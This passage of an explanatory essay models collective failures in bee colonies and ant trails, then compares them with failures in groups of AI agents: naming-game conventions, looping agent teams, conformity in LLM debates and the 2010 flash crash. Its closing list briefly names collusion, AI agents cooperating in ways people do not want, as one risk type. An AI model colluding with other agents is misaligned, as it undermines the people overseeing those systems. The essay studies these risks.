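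At this death rate, then, the colony fails either way, by starving or by raising too few young. Precocious foraging is a reasonable response to a food shortage, and it ruins the colony only because foragers keep dying. Clint Perry, who led the main experiment on precocious foragers, takes a similar view in Queen Mary University of London's *'Stressed' young bees could be the cause of colony collapse*. He thinks early foraging is probably adaptive but could be catastrophic if the deaths go on too long or the hive is too small to withstand them.

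### How far can we trust the threshold?

Khoury and colleagues compared their 2011 model with measurements from four real colonies. In the two large colonies, the predicted age at first foraging was within a day of the observed age. In the two small ones, the prediction was too low, by about two days in one and six in the other. Foragers in all four colonies survived for 6.5 to 8.8 days, so every colony was far from the threshold and the comparison does not test it.

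The assumption that hive bees never die is also wrong. *Honeybee lifespan*, an analysis of two large sets of flight records, found that 40% of workers died before they were 15 days old and that half never became foragers. Many probably died on orientation flights, short trips on which a bee learns her surroundings.

Colonies are more fragile when some bees die soon after becoming adults. In *A deeper understanding of system interactions can explain contradictory field results* (2022), Breda, Frizzera and colleagues added these early deaths to the model and derived a new formula for the threshold forager death rate. The threshold falls from 0.355 to 0.257 if 20% of new adults die almost at once, and to 0.139 if half do, which is lower than the forager death rate in healthy colonies.

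That last figure is too pessimistic, since many of the bees in the flight records probably did some nursing before they died. Real colonies evidently survive heavy early losses, so some of the model's other values must be wrong too. The model gives good reason to think a threshold exists, but 0.355 is not a safe figure to apply to a real hive.

One study put measurements of bees lost after eating a pesticide into the model and concluded that the pesticide might contribute to colony collapse. Guez (2013) criticised that study in *Henry et al. (2012) homing failure formula, assumptions, and basic mathematics*, particularly the assumption that deaths inside the hive are negligible.

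### Do precocious foragers really do worse?

In *Rapid behavioral maturation accelerates failure of stressed honey bee colonies*, Perry, Søvik and colleagues (2015) tested this by varying worker ages in experimental colonies. Some colonies had workers of mixed ages, while others had only young workers of about the same age from the same source colonies. With no old foragers to delay them, more bees in the young colonies began foraging before they were 14 days old.

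The researchers glued tiny radio tags to bees and followed their flights for 40 days. Bees that began foraging unusually young made far fewer trips over their lives and were more likely to die on their first flights. Senaratne reports in *To Bee or Not to Bee* that they also spent less time outside the hive. A colony made up entirely of young bees is unusual in other ways, so conditions in the colony, rather than the bees' age, may explain some of the difference.

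Inexperience is one likely reason for their poor performance. In *Honey bees increase their foraging performance and frequency of pollen trips*, another tracking study, the most experienced bees were the most efficient foragers. New foragers can quickly match the number of trips a lost veteran made, but they may bring back less from each trip until they gain experience.

Some stressed bees never forage. Twombly Ellis and Rangel (2024), in *Stress drives premature hive exiting behavior that leads to death*, describe young workers that leave the hive before they can fly and die soon afterwards, and link this behavior to stress during the pupal stage. The colony gets nothing from these bees, whereas a precocious forager may bring back some food.

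It is less clear which stresses start the loop. Three studies of different stresses had different results:

| Stress | When bees started foraging | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Too little pollen during larval life | Two days earlier in one trial, four to five days earlier in another, no change in a third | Bees that foraged did so on fewer days |
| Heavier infestation with *Varroa* mites | Earlier | Bees also stopped earlier, so the time they spent as foragers did not differ |
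| Pesticide | No change | Bees changed how they foraged for pollen |

The pollen results come from *Honey Bee Workers That Are Pollen Stressed as Larvae Become Poor Foragers*, the mite results from *Balancing Varroa management and honey bee resilience*, and the pesticide results from *Accelerated abdominal lipid depletion from pesticide treatment alters honey bee pollen foraging*.

The mite result fits the 2011 model well, since bees that start foraging earlier and forage for the usual time have shorter lives. It does not support the further claim that precocious foragers also die sooner after they start. That claim could be true only after some stresses, or mainly in colonies that have lost nearly all their older bees.

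### Why might the end come suddenly?

Collapsing colonies can lose most of their adults within a few weeks, but in the 2011 model a doomed colony takes about 200 days to get close to zero. Its decline slows as it shrinks because the equation for births lets each bee raise more brood when there are fewer bees. At *m* = 0.40, a colony of 20,000 bees loses nearly 4% of its adults a day, while one of 2,000 loses about 1%.

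In a second version of the model, Khoury and colleagues showed that the decline is faster if younger foragers die sooner. Perry and colleagues built a new model based on their findings from the tagged bees. When forager deaths stayed high, the foragers became younger and younger, the death rate rose further, and the number of adults suddenly plunged. The model colony was left with brood, food and few adults.

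The collapse occurred only in the model. The experiment showed how individual precocious foragers perform, and the simulation estimated what this might do to a colony. Biofortified's *What makes honeybee colonies collapse* (2015) nevertheless credits Perry with having replicated colony collapse disorder without pesticides.

A colony can also run short of food or leave food behind when it dies, depending on the death rate, *m*. Khoury and colleagues started their 2013 model with 16,000 hive bees, 8,000 foragers and no food or brood. When *m* was 0.1 or 0.3, the colony survived and kept adding to its food stores. At 0.42, it settled at a small size with a small, constant store. At 0.5, it died with food still in the hive, probably because the bees disappeared faster than they could eat it.

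A different reason for a sudden end is that a colony may need a minimum number of bees. Dennis and Kemp (2016), in *How Hives Collapse*, point out that a queen cannot start a hive without a sizeable swarm, and that the packages of bees sold for this purpose contain about 11,000 on average. A small colony also struggles to keep its brood warm. Dennis and Kemp therefore assume that the death rate rises as the colony shrinks:

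d*N*/d*t* = *λN*/(*θ* + *N*) − [*μ* + *aβ*/(*β* + *N*)]*N*.

The first term again represents new adults, at most *λ* a day. Each bee's daily death rate is *μ* in a very large colony and up to *μ* + *a* in a tiny one. The constant *β* is the colony size at which the extra risk has fallen by half.

For illustration, take *λ* = 2,000, *θ* = 27,000, *a* = 0.06 and *β* = 2,000, and vary the basic death rate *μ*:

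| Basic death rate a day | Colony dies out if it starts below | Otherwise it settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0% | 2,200 bees | 15,800 bees |
| 4.5% | 4,500 bees | 8,300 bees |
| 5.0% | Any size | No stable size |

In the first two rows, the colony has two stable outcomes under the same conditions, a large population or none. A small rise in the death rate both reduces the healthy size and raises the minimum, so a colony of 4,000 bees could recover at 4.0% but not at 4.5%.

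The two models imply different ways to save a failing colony. In the 2011 model, reducing the death rate below the threshold is enough as long as any bees are left, while adding bees without reducing deaths only delays collapse. In Dennis and Kemp's model, which shows a form of hysteresis, a colony that has fallen below the minimum size still dies after the stress has gone unless a beekeeper adds bees.

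Small colonies seem to struggle more in reality than Khoury's models suggest. The 2013 paper compared its results with hives that had started at different sizes. Colonies of about 37,000 bees gained 17.7 milligrams of honey per bee per day, almost exactly as the model predicted. Colonies of about 2,300 gained only 2.6 milligrams, while the model predicted 23.9. This is consistent with a minimum viable colony size but does not show what that size is.

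### Does this explain colony collapse disorder?

In the winter of 2006–07, some American beekeepers reported losing 30 to 90% of their hives. In many of the dead colonies, the adult bees had gone, leaving brood and stored food behind, with few dead bees in or around the hive. Researchers named the condition colony collapse disorder (CCD). According to Biofortified, a diagnosis also requires a healthy queen and mostly young bees among the remaining adults, and mites or the gut parasite *Nosema* must not be the evident cause of death.

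In an ordinary winter death, by contrast, the bees may starve because they cannot reach their honey, and they usually leave many bodies in the hive. CCD accounts for only some dead colonies, though news stories often treat them all as cases of it. Dennis and Kemp cite estimates that link it to between a third and a half of average winter losses of 30%, or 10 to 15% of all colonies.

*Modeling Honey Bee Populations* gives the historical loss rate as 10 to 15%, so losses had risen by 15 to 20 percentage points. Even if every colony lost to CCD would otherwise have survived, the disorder would probably not account for the whole increase.

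The foraging loop explains several features that distinguish CCD from ordinary colony death. Foragers die away from the hive, so they leave few bodies there. Hive bees abandon the brood to replace them. The last adults are young because the older ones have already left. Food may remain because the population falls faster than the stores.

These models don't fully match real collapses. According to Senaratne, the young foragers in Perry's model used up all the colony's food, whereas real hives had stores left, which the researchers suggested might not be nutritious enough. Khoury and colleagues acknowledged that their first model did not reproduce the total abandonment seen in CCD. Some colonies may abscond, with the queen and all the remaining bees leaving together, which a model of foragers dying one by one cannot represent.

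The loop also doesn't explain what was killing the foragers. Mites, viruses, pesticides or poor nutrition could each start it. Dennis and Kemp note that the first comprehensive survey of affected colonies considered at least 61 variables and could link CCD only to interactions between pathogens and other stresses. We would expect roughly this result if different stresses can cause the same kind of collapse, but also if researchers had missed the main cause.

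### What killed so many American colonies in 2024–25?

American beekeepers lost even more colonies in 2024–25. Auburn University's *U.S. Beekeeping Survey reveals highest honey bee colony losses during 2024-2025* estimates the annual loss at 55.6%, the highest since the survey began in 2010. The survey covered 2,453 beekeepers with 219,097 colonies, about 8.4% of the country's honey-producing colonies.

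A separate survey by Project Apis m., which included more commercial beekeepers, found higher losses. Thompson (2025), in *Scientists identify culprit behind biggest-ever U.S. honey bee die-off*, puts commercial losses at 62% between June 2024 and January 2025. FreshFruitPortal's *Virus from parasitic mites are behind U.S. honey bee colony decline* (2025) reports that a total of 1.7 million colonies were lost, at an estimated cost of $600 million.

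Scientists from the US Department of Agriculture collected bees and mites early in 2025, while many colonies were still collapsing. According to Growing Produce's *New Research Shines Light on What's Behind Honey Bee Losses*, the samples came from six large commercial operations that managed nearly 184,000 colonies. The scientists found high levels of viruses spread by *Varroa destructor*, a mite that feeds on bees and breeds in the cells where their young develop.

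Beekeepers control the mite mainly with a chemical called amitraz. UC ANR, the University of California's agriculture and natural resources division, reports that every mite the scientists examined had genetic markers for resistance to amitraz. If treatments no longer work, mites and their viruses can build up even in regularly treated hives.

This makes mites and viruses the leading suspected causes, but it doesn't prove that they caused the losses. The resistant mites came from surviving colonies as well as collapsed ones, so resistance alone cannot explain why some died and others lived. Losses also varied enormously between operations, as Karas notes in *How Regenerative Agriculture Could Play a Role in Preventing Honey Bee Colony*. The Honey Bee Health Coalition's *New data confirm catastrophic honey bee colony losses* lists weather, hive management and chemical exposure among the other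 factors researchers set out to examine.

Viruses could produce such uneven results even among similar bees. Deformed wing virus, which *Varroa* carries, weakens a bee's immune system, which lets the virus multiply and weaken it further. In Breda and colleagues' model of a single bee's health, this positive feedback can create two stable states, so two almost identical bees under the same stress may end up in different states, one healthy and the other fatally ill.

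To test this, the researchers fed the virus to larvae and kept the adults in cages. Untreated bees had a median life of 18 days, and the middle half of their lifespans spanned five days. Treated bees had a median life of ten days, and the middle half spanned 12 days, with some bees dying very young and others living much longer. Two stable states would produce this wider spread, but so could a more harmful dose in some larvae than in others. About three of the eight bees sampled from the untreated group tested positive for the virus.

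*Varroa* and its viruses can readily start the foraging loop because they harm both brood and adults. The colony loses foragers while raising fewer replacements. Khoury and colleagues suggested in 2011 that such stresses would leave colonies especially vulnerable.

It is still uncertain whether the loop contributed to the losses of 2024–25, because mites and viruses can kill enough bees to destroy a colony on their own. To find out, researchers would have to tag bees in infested colonies before the colonies failed. If the age at first foraging fell sharply and the number of adults then dropped faster than infection alone could explain, the loop was probably involved. If large numbers of bees were dying before they left the hive, the loop would have contributed little.

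## Do these failures share one mathematical structure?

In Dennis and Kemp's model, a hive has two stable outcomes under the same conditions, and a colony that stress pushes into the bad one may stay there after the stress has gone. Trail lock-in seems to have the same structure. Positive feedback plays some part in ant mills and split swarms too, but they fit this structure only in part, or only in some models.

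### What exactly are bistability and hysteresis?

Let *x* be the state of a colony, such as the number of ants on a trail, and let *p* be a condition, such as the colony's size. The state changes at a rate d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *p*) and is steady when *f* is zero. A steady state is stable if the colony returns to it after a small disturbance.

Bistability means that two stable states exist at the same value of *p*. An unstable steady state between them acts as a threshold. A colony moves to the higher stable state if it starts above the threshold and to the lower one if it starts below.

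A tipping point is a value of *p* at which a stable state disappears or stops being stable. Hysteresis means that the colony's state depends on past values of *p* as well as the present one.

On a graph with the condition *p* on the horizontal axis and the colony's state on the vertical axis, the steady states form an S-shaped curve in the standard case. The bottom and top of the S are the two stable states, and the middle stretch, which doubles back, is the threshold between them. As *p* increases, the colony follows the bottom of the S until it ends, then jumps to the top. If *p* then decreases, the colony stays at the top well past the point where it jumped up, and drops only where the top of the S ends. These two ends are different tipping points, and between them the colony's state depends on its history.

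### Does a trail have two stable states?

The best direct evidence comes from Pharaoh's ants. In 2001 Madeleine Beekman, David Sumpter and Francis Ratnieks published a model of a colony of *n* ants, *x* of which are using a trail to a feeder:

d*x*/d*t* = (*α* + *βx*)(*n* − *x*) − *sx*/(*s* + *x*).

The first term is the rate at which ants join the trail. Each of the *n* − *x* ants not on the trail finds the food by herself at rate *α*, or by following the trail at rate *βx*, which rises with the number of ants already marking it. The second term is the rate at which ants lose the trail. Each ant on the trail loses it at rate *s*/(*s* + *x*), so an ant is less likely to lose a busy trail than a faint one.

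This example uses *α* = 0.006, *β* = 0.00015 and *s* = 10, with rates per minute. In a colony of 700 with 20 ants on the trail, about 6.1 ants join each minute and 6.7 get lost, so the trail fades. With 60 ants on it, about 9.6 join and 8.6 get lost, so the trail grows. The table gives the steady states for this and other colony sizes.

| Colony size | Ants using a faint trail | Threshold | Ants using a strong trail |
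|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2 | – | – |
| 500 | 5 | 124 | 321 |
| 700 | 11 | 42 | 597 |
| 900 | – | – | 824 |

With these values, a growing colony has almost no trail until it reaches about 760 ants, when most of the workers join one. If the colony then shrinks, the trail lasts until only about 465 ants are left.

The researchers tested the model by putting a feeder of sugar solution 50 centimetres from the nest and counting the extra ants it attracted (Myers, 2006, *Phase Transitions in Insect Populations*). Colonies of 600 or fewer ants did not forage by trail, while those of 700 or more did, according to *How many more is different?* (Calvert, Richa and Randall, 2025). Some trials with the larger colonies still produced no trail.

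The researchers then gave colonies of 300 and 700 ants a head start. They left the feeder beside the nest until 20 to 40 ants were feeding, then moved it to the usual distance. The head start made no detectable difference to the colonies of 300. In the colonies of 700, the number of ants at the feeder rose by an average of 4.6 with a head start and 2.6 without one.

That is what we would expect if a colony of 700 ants lies between the two tipping points and a colony of 300 lies below both. But a difference of two ants is small compared with the reported spread of 3.3 around each average. Myers adds that some colonies may have failed to form a trail because they happened to contain fewer foragers, which would produce varied results without two stable states. The arena also stayed the same size throughout, so larger colonies were denser too, as Calvert and colleagues point out.

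The head-start trials are evidence of bistability at one colony size, but they do not locate either tipping point. To find both, researchers would have to add ants until a trail formed, then remove them a few at a time until it failed.

A sudden change isn't enough to show bistability either. If *α* is 0.02 instead of 0.006, the same equation has only one steady state at every colony size. The number of ants on the trail still rises from 20 to 100 as the colony grows from 310 to 360, but it follows the same path back down as the colony shrinks. The swarm model of Rauch and colleagues also has a continuous transition.

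Even colonies of the same species may have different kinds of transition. Udiani (2015) modelled foraging in harvester ants and found that some colony parameters give a simple threshold, where foraging continues if each successful forager brings out more than one recruit on average. Other parameters give a range with two stable outcomes, and which one the colony reaches depends on what its foragers are doing at the start.

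### What changes when there are two feeders?

Lock-in is about which of two trails the ants use. Stamatios Nicolis and Jean-Louis Deneubourg analysed this choice in 1999. Calvert and colleagues write the model as

d*C*ᵢ/d*t* = *φqp*ᵢ − *νC*ᵢ,

where *C*ᵢ is the pheromone on trail *i*, *φ* the rate at which ants leave the nest, *q* the amount each ant lays, *ν* the evaporation rate and *p*ᵢ the chance that an ant takes trail *i*, given by the choice formula.

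At steady state, the two trails hold a total of *φq*/*ν*. With the values for *L. niger*, the ants split evenly when this total is below 12 marks and favour one trail when it is higher. The parameters that Calvert and colleagues take from Nicolis and Deneubourg give a total of 150 marks, far above the threshold.

With two identical feeders, the system is bistable because either feeder can take the lead, but it shows no hysteresis as traffic changes. The split is nine to four at 13 marks and 18 to two at 20. If traffic then falls, the lead shrinks through the same values and vanishes at 12 marks, where it began. The S-shaped curve appears only when one feeder's quality changes relative to the other's.

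Suppose a colony is using feeder A, whose trail holds 100 marks when every ant uses it. By the same equations, the colony won't switch to feeder B until each ant lays 4.6 times as many marks for B as for A. It then won't return to A until marking for B falls below 0.44 times marking for A. If A's trail holds only 20 marks, the colony switches to B at 1.25 times A's marking and returns below 0.87 times.

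*L. niger* lays only 43% more marks for strong syrup than for weak. A colony with the stronger trail would therefore never switch in either direction, while one with the weaker trail could complete the loop in a laboratory test.

A colony can also come to prefer one of two equal paths without having a stable lopsided state. In a model by Föllmer and Kirman, which Calvert and colleagues describe, an ant switches paths spontaneously at a rate *s*, or is recruited by an ant from the other path at a rate *r* times the share of ants there. Recruitment in the two directions cancels on average, so the equation for the average has only one steady state, an even split. But in a small colony, all the ants can end up on one path by chance and stay there until one switches spontaneously. With *r* = 1 and *s* = 0.02, this happens in colonies of fewer than about 50 ants.

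Föllmer and Kirman's model predicts that small colonies concentrate on one path and large ones use both, whereas the pheromone model predicts the reverse. Calvert and colleagues know of no experiment that has settled which prediction holds for ants. The cockroaches that split evenly between food sources in groups of 50 but gathered at one in groups of 200 fit the pheromone model's pattern, although they lay no trail.

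Very large groups may spread out across feeding sites again. Zabzina, Dussutour and colleagues (2014), in *Symmetry Restoring Bifurcation in Collective Decision-Making*, combined positive feedback with a limit on the flow to each site. In their model, groups concentrate on one site above a critical size and split evenly again above a second, larger size. The model is consistent with the behaviour of three strains of slime mould. *The modelling cycle for collective animal behaviour* describes a similar sequence in ants, which choose at random when traffic is low, use one trail as it increases, and use two when the food becomes crowded. Lock-in may therefore be a problem mainly at intermediate levels of traffic.

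### Which failures fit?

Trail lock-in fits best. In the classic experiments, colonies given two paths or feeders from the start chose differently from colonies given the second one later. *Myrmica sabuleti* colonies also behaved as if there were a tipping point, leaving their feeder for one ten times as strong but not for one twice as strong. We can't tell from the mathematics what produces the effect of history, though. In *L. niger*, it could be the ants' memories as much as the trail.

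Deadlocks and split swarms have nearly the opposite problem. When two options are equal, a team or swarm gets stuck if its feedback is too weak to break the tie. Jeanson and colleagues note that an even number of negative interactions can produce positive feedback. Stop signals work this way in bees choosing between two sites, since scouts for site A silence scouts for site B, which leaves fewer bees to silence A's scouts.

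Stronger feedback would therefore help an evenly divided swarm but make lock-in worse. A team carrying a load can both deadlock and get stuck in a dead end. For a swarm to split in the air, two sites must also reach a quorum, a condition that the tie-breaking equations leave out.

In a mill, the two stable states are clockwise and anticlockwise. Young locusts, which march in groups, face the same kind of choice. Myers describes an experiment in which Buhl and colleagues put them in a ring-shaped arena. At low density the locusts did not line up. At intermediate density they marched the same way round but sometimes all reversed, and at high density they kept one direction throughout the trial. Termites can mill with some going clockwise while others go anticlockwise, according to *Emergent dynamical phases and collective motion in termites*.

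But the closed path harms the ants equally whichever way they run around it. Milling and ordinary wandering could also be two stable states if faster ants strengthen the trail, but that remains a hypothesis.

Hive collapse has a different structure, because the colony isn't choosing between similar options. In Khoury's basic model, extinction is the only stable state when the death rate is above a threshold. The model has no hysteresis, because any surviving bees can rebuild the colony once the death rate falls below the threshold.

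Dennis and Kemp's model adds hysteresis by making small colonies more vulnerable. With the illustrative values used for it earlier, a large colony still has about 6,100 bees when the basic death rate passes 4.6% a day and the colony collapses. If it has shrunk to 1,000 bees before conditions improve, it recovers only if the rate falls below 3.1%. A colony of only a few bees would need a rate below 1.4%.

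No single mathematical structure covers all five failures. Most of them involve positive feedback, but it is just as common when things go well. Bonabeau and colleagues list the possibility of several stable states and abrupt changes at critical values among the signatures of self-organisation in general. Their example of an abrupt change is termites building pillars from soil pellets. Each pellet carries a scent that prompts termites to add more pellets, but if there are too few builders, the scent disappears between visits and no pillar forms.

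Hysteresis can also be useful. McCreery, Gemayel and colleagues (2022), in *Hysteresis stabilizes dynamic control of self-assembled army ant constructions*, studied the bridges that army ants build from their own bodies across gaps between leaves and other unstable supports. Leaves move often, so ants that adjusted their bridge fully to every movement would be constantly rebuilding it.

### What would count as evidence of hysteresis?

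To demonstrate hysteresis, researchers have to change a condition in both directions and find that the group's state at a given value depends on the direction of change. They also have to wait at each value until the group settles. An *L. niger* trail mark lasts 47 minutes on average, so a colony whose food changes every ten minutes would lag behind the changes even if it had only one stable state.

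McCreery and colleagues came close to this design in their field experiments on army ant bridges, where they changed the size of the gaps and recorded how the bridges responded. They found hysteresis, but in a structure that works well.

Among the failures, lock-in again has the most relevant data. The trials that introduced a feeder or short cut late changed conditions in only one direction. Latty and colleagues made feeders both better and worse, but their Argentine ants already had trails to several feeders, which could have moved the two tipping points close together or removed them.

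For the other four failures, the evidence for hysteresis comes mainly from models. The tagged-bee experiments, for example, did not test whether a collapsing colony recovers at a death rate lower than the one that started its collapse. Researchers could test this directly by raising forager losses in a set of hives, reducing them again when the colonies reached different sizes, and recording which colonies recovered. Only Dennis and Kemp's model predicts that the smallest colonies would die even after losses were reduced.

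### Could slower recovery warn of a tipping point?

As a system approaches a tipping point of this kind, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances because the forces that pull it back to its stable state weaken. The recovery time is the time a small disturbance takes to shrink to 37% of its original size. In a model with one variable, it equals one divided by the steepness of *f* at the stable state, where *f* falls through zero. The table shows this time for the Pharaoh's ant and Dennis and Kemp models, with the same illustrative values as before.

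| Model | Condition | Tipping point | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong ant trail | 700 ants | 465 ants | 12 minutes |
| Strong ant trail | 500 ants | 465 ants | 35 minutes |
| Strong ant trail | 470 ants | 465 ants | 92 minutes |
| Large hive | Death rate of 4.0% a day | 4.6% a day | 90 days |
| Large hive | Death rate of 4.5% a day | 4.6% a day | 250 days |

The signal would be easy to look for on a trail. Researchers could remove a few ants, time how long traffic took to return to normal, and repeat the test as they made the colony smaller. In a hive, the signal would probably come too late, because recovery would take months even when the colony was fairly safe, and by then the season, food supply and number of mites would all have changed.

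Slower recovery also doesn't show that a collapse would be hard to reverse, because it occurs near the extinction threshold even in Khoury's basic model, which has no hysteresis. It gives no warning if conditions change suddenly, as when a pesticide kills many foragers in a day.

Lock-in and split swarms may have no detectable warning signs, because they usually begin when one option gains an early lead or the group divides evenly under constant conditions, not when the colony gradually approaches a tipping point.

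The locusts are the closest thing to insect data on warning signs, because they reversed direction at intermediate densities but not at high ones. Reversals in a crowd that had been marching steadily could therefore mean it was close to losing its common direction. But Buhl and colleagues compared groups of different densities and did not use reversals to predict a change in any one group.

For a hive, the age at which bees start foraging may be a more practical measure than recovery time. In Khoury's model, this age falls from about 18 days in a healthy colony to under 11 at the threshold, and researchers could detect such a drop within a few weeks by tagging bees. They would still need to find out how low the age can fall in a real colony that survives.

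## Have groups of AI agents failed in similar ways?

An AI agent is a software system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, often by using tools or exchanging messages with other agents. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained to produce text. Companies and researchers now run these agents in groups, and some groups have failed in ways that resemble the insect failures.

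As with insects, a bad outcome among AI agents is a collective failure only if it came from their interactions. This is hard to check because many agents are copies of one model and can all make the same mistake without influencing one another.

### How do agents settle on a shared convention?

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. The program repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Each agent gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see only the results of its own last five meetings and was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

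At first several letters were about equally popular, but then one spread until every agent used it. Three of the four models reached agreement within 15 rounds, while the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement at a similar speed.

This is symmetry breaking, driven by feedback through the agents' memories. An agent nearly always kept its letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. That rule alone would not produce agreement, because with two letters a mismatched pair would swap and leave the totals unchanged. A lead can grow because users of the more common letter match more often, and earlier matches make an agent less likely to switch after a mismatch. In tests of Llama 3.1 with the letters Q and M, an agent stayed with M after a mismatch 0.5% of the time if that was its only meeting, and 16% of the time if it had matched on M before.

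The same tests show how a group can develop a bias that its members lack. Agents with no history chose M and Q about equally, but after one match and one mismatch, an agent stayed with M 16% of the time and with Q only 6%. All 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M. The evidence of bias was weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where 26 of 40 groups chose M. Fair coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

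Ashery and colleagues then tested how easily a minority could overturn a convention. Once a whole group was using one letter, they introduced agents that always gave the other.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
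| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q even without any committed agents. With the other three models, an undisturbed group kept whichever letter it started with, so both conventions were stable. If committed agents got such a group to switch and then left, the group should keep the new letter, which would be a form of hysteresis.

The thresholds are specific to this set-up. For every model except Llama 3, the table gives the smallest minority that succeeded within 30 rounds, and a smaller one might have succeeded with more rounds. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may have quite different thresholds.

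The experiment resembles ants choosing between identical feeders, except that memory rather than pheromone locks in the choice. The same mechanism could cause a collective failure if some letters were better than others, but here they all work equally well, so the group loses nothing by settling on M.

### Do working teams go round in circles?

Teams of agents can also fail at practical work. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines seven systems in which agents divide up a job and pass messages to one another, and sorts their failures into 14 types.

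The latest version of the study covers more than 1,600 records of AI agent teams at work. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reports that failure rates ranged from 41% to 87% across the systems. The most common type of failure was repeating a step, at 15.7%, and not recognising when to stop accounted for another 12.4%.

A team of AI agents that repeats finished work and doesn't recognize when to stop is rather like an ant mill. Both groups keep responding to their own earlier output without the cue that would normally stop them, which for the ants is a nest or prey and for the agents is a sign that the job is done.

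But these rates don't show that the agents caused one another to keep repeating themselves, since an agent working alone can repeat itself too. Running the same tasks with a single agent would show how much of the repetition depends on the team.

Repetition is not a reliable sign of failure either. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same list of failure types to newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones, so some of the repetition was probably a normal part of searching for an answer.

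Many team failures also have little to do with interaction. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites an earlier, smaller version of the study by Cemri and colleagues, in which about 42% of failures came from how people had specified the task or designed the system, and about 37% from misalignment between agents. A team that fails because its instructions were unclear is more like a colony drowned by a flood than one caught in a mill, because the failure didn't start with how its members interacted.

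### Do agents hold on to a wrong answer together?

In a debate, several agents answer a question separately, read one another's answers and reasoning, and then answer again over further rounds. This is meant to help them catch one another's mistakes.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran 7,300 tasks this way, on subjects including medicine, finance, ethics and coding. Their agents used openly available models, many of them small. The group's final answer was wrong in 3,543 cases, and the researchers analysed the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round.

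They found a failure to recover from an error in 94.9% of the failed debates and a fault in how the group reached agreement in 83.4%. The first figure is less striking than it looks, because a debate that ends with the wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover. A comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative:

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
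| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Persistently misframing the question | 8% | 60% |

Agents reasoned badly about as often in successful debates as in failed ones, but the successful groups were much less likely to agree too early or stay with a wrong framing. Errors of agreement also became more common in the second round, when agents first saw one another's answers.

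Agreeing too early and ignoring corrections may reinforce each other. Debates in which agents had agreed too early were 1.6 times as likely to later have agents ignore a correction as debates at the same stage without early agreement. Debates in which agents had ignored a correction were 1.2 times as likely to later have agents agree too early as debates at the same stage without an ignored correction. If each error causes the other, this is positive feedback, but Pitre and colleagues note that the pattern does not establish causation.

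The debates resemble trail lock-in most closely. Their figures imply that the group ended up wrong 66% of the time when the first-round majority was wrong, but only 9% of the time when that majority was right. Agents in a correct minority changed the outcome in about 30% of cases. Like the few ants that find a rich feeder late, they usually could not shift the group to the better option.

Unlike ants at a fork, though, the other agents could read the reasons for the better answer. Debate also helped overall. The first-round majority was right in 39% of debates, and the final answer was right in 56%. The exception was ethics questions, where the share of correct answers fell from 70.5% to 61.5%.

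Conformity cannot explain all of the wrong answers, because agents that share a model also share its gaps in knowledge and might have stayed wrong even if they had answered alone in every round. Missing information was evidently a large part of the problem, since letting agents look up documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that required combining several facts. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

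Pitre and colleagues cite other evidence that interaction can do harm. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, a 2025 study by Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, debate sometimes reduced accuracy because agents gave up correct answers after reading their peers' responses. Those agents had the right answers before the debate, so a lack of knowledge can't explain their errors. Pitre and colleagues also cite *From Spark to Fire* (2026), in which Xie and colleagues model how errors cascade through a team and test a way to limit the spread by controlling messages.

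### What fed back in the 2010 flash crash?

Automated traders amplified one another's behaviour long before language-model agents existed. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of their losses. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

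On a day when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sped up.

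The regulators describe these traders passing contracts to one another like a hot potato. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover.

A simple calculation shows how strong this loop could have been. Suppose that each contract the program sold led to *k* contracts of trading in the next minute, counting resales. The program would then sell another 0.09*k* contracts. If *k* were 5, its selling would eventually level off at about 1.8 times the rate without feedback. Selling would keep accelerating by itself only if *k* were above about 11. The feedback could therefore have worsened the crash without being strong enough to keep selling accelerating, particularly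 as falling prices also drove buyers out of the market.

The traders could see prices, orders and volume, but not one another's plans. Heavy volume usually means plenty of buyers, so a large seller can reasonably use it as a guide. Here much of the volume came from traders passing the same contracts around, as the scent in an ant mill comes from the ants' own earlier laps. The traders were not on a closed path like the ants, because each round of selling also changed the price, and low prices eventually brought buyers back. Unlike a mill, the market also had a built-in pause.

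### Does it matter whether the agents share a goal?

Ants in a colony have a common interest in its success, whereas traders compete. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use differences of this kind to sort failures among AI agents into three types:

- **Miscoordination:** agents with compatible goals fail to work together.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals fail to cooperate and may harm one another.
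- **Collusion:** agents cooperate in ways that people don't want.

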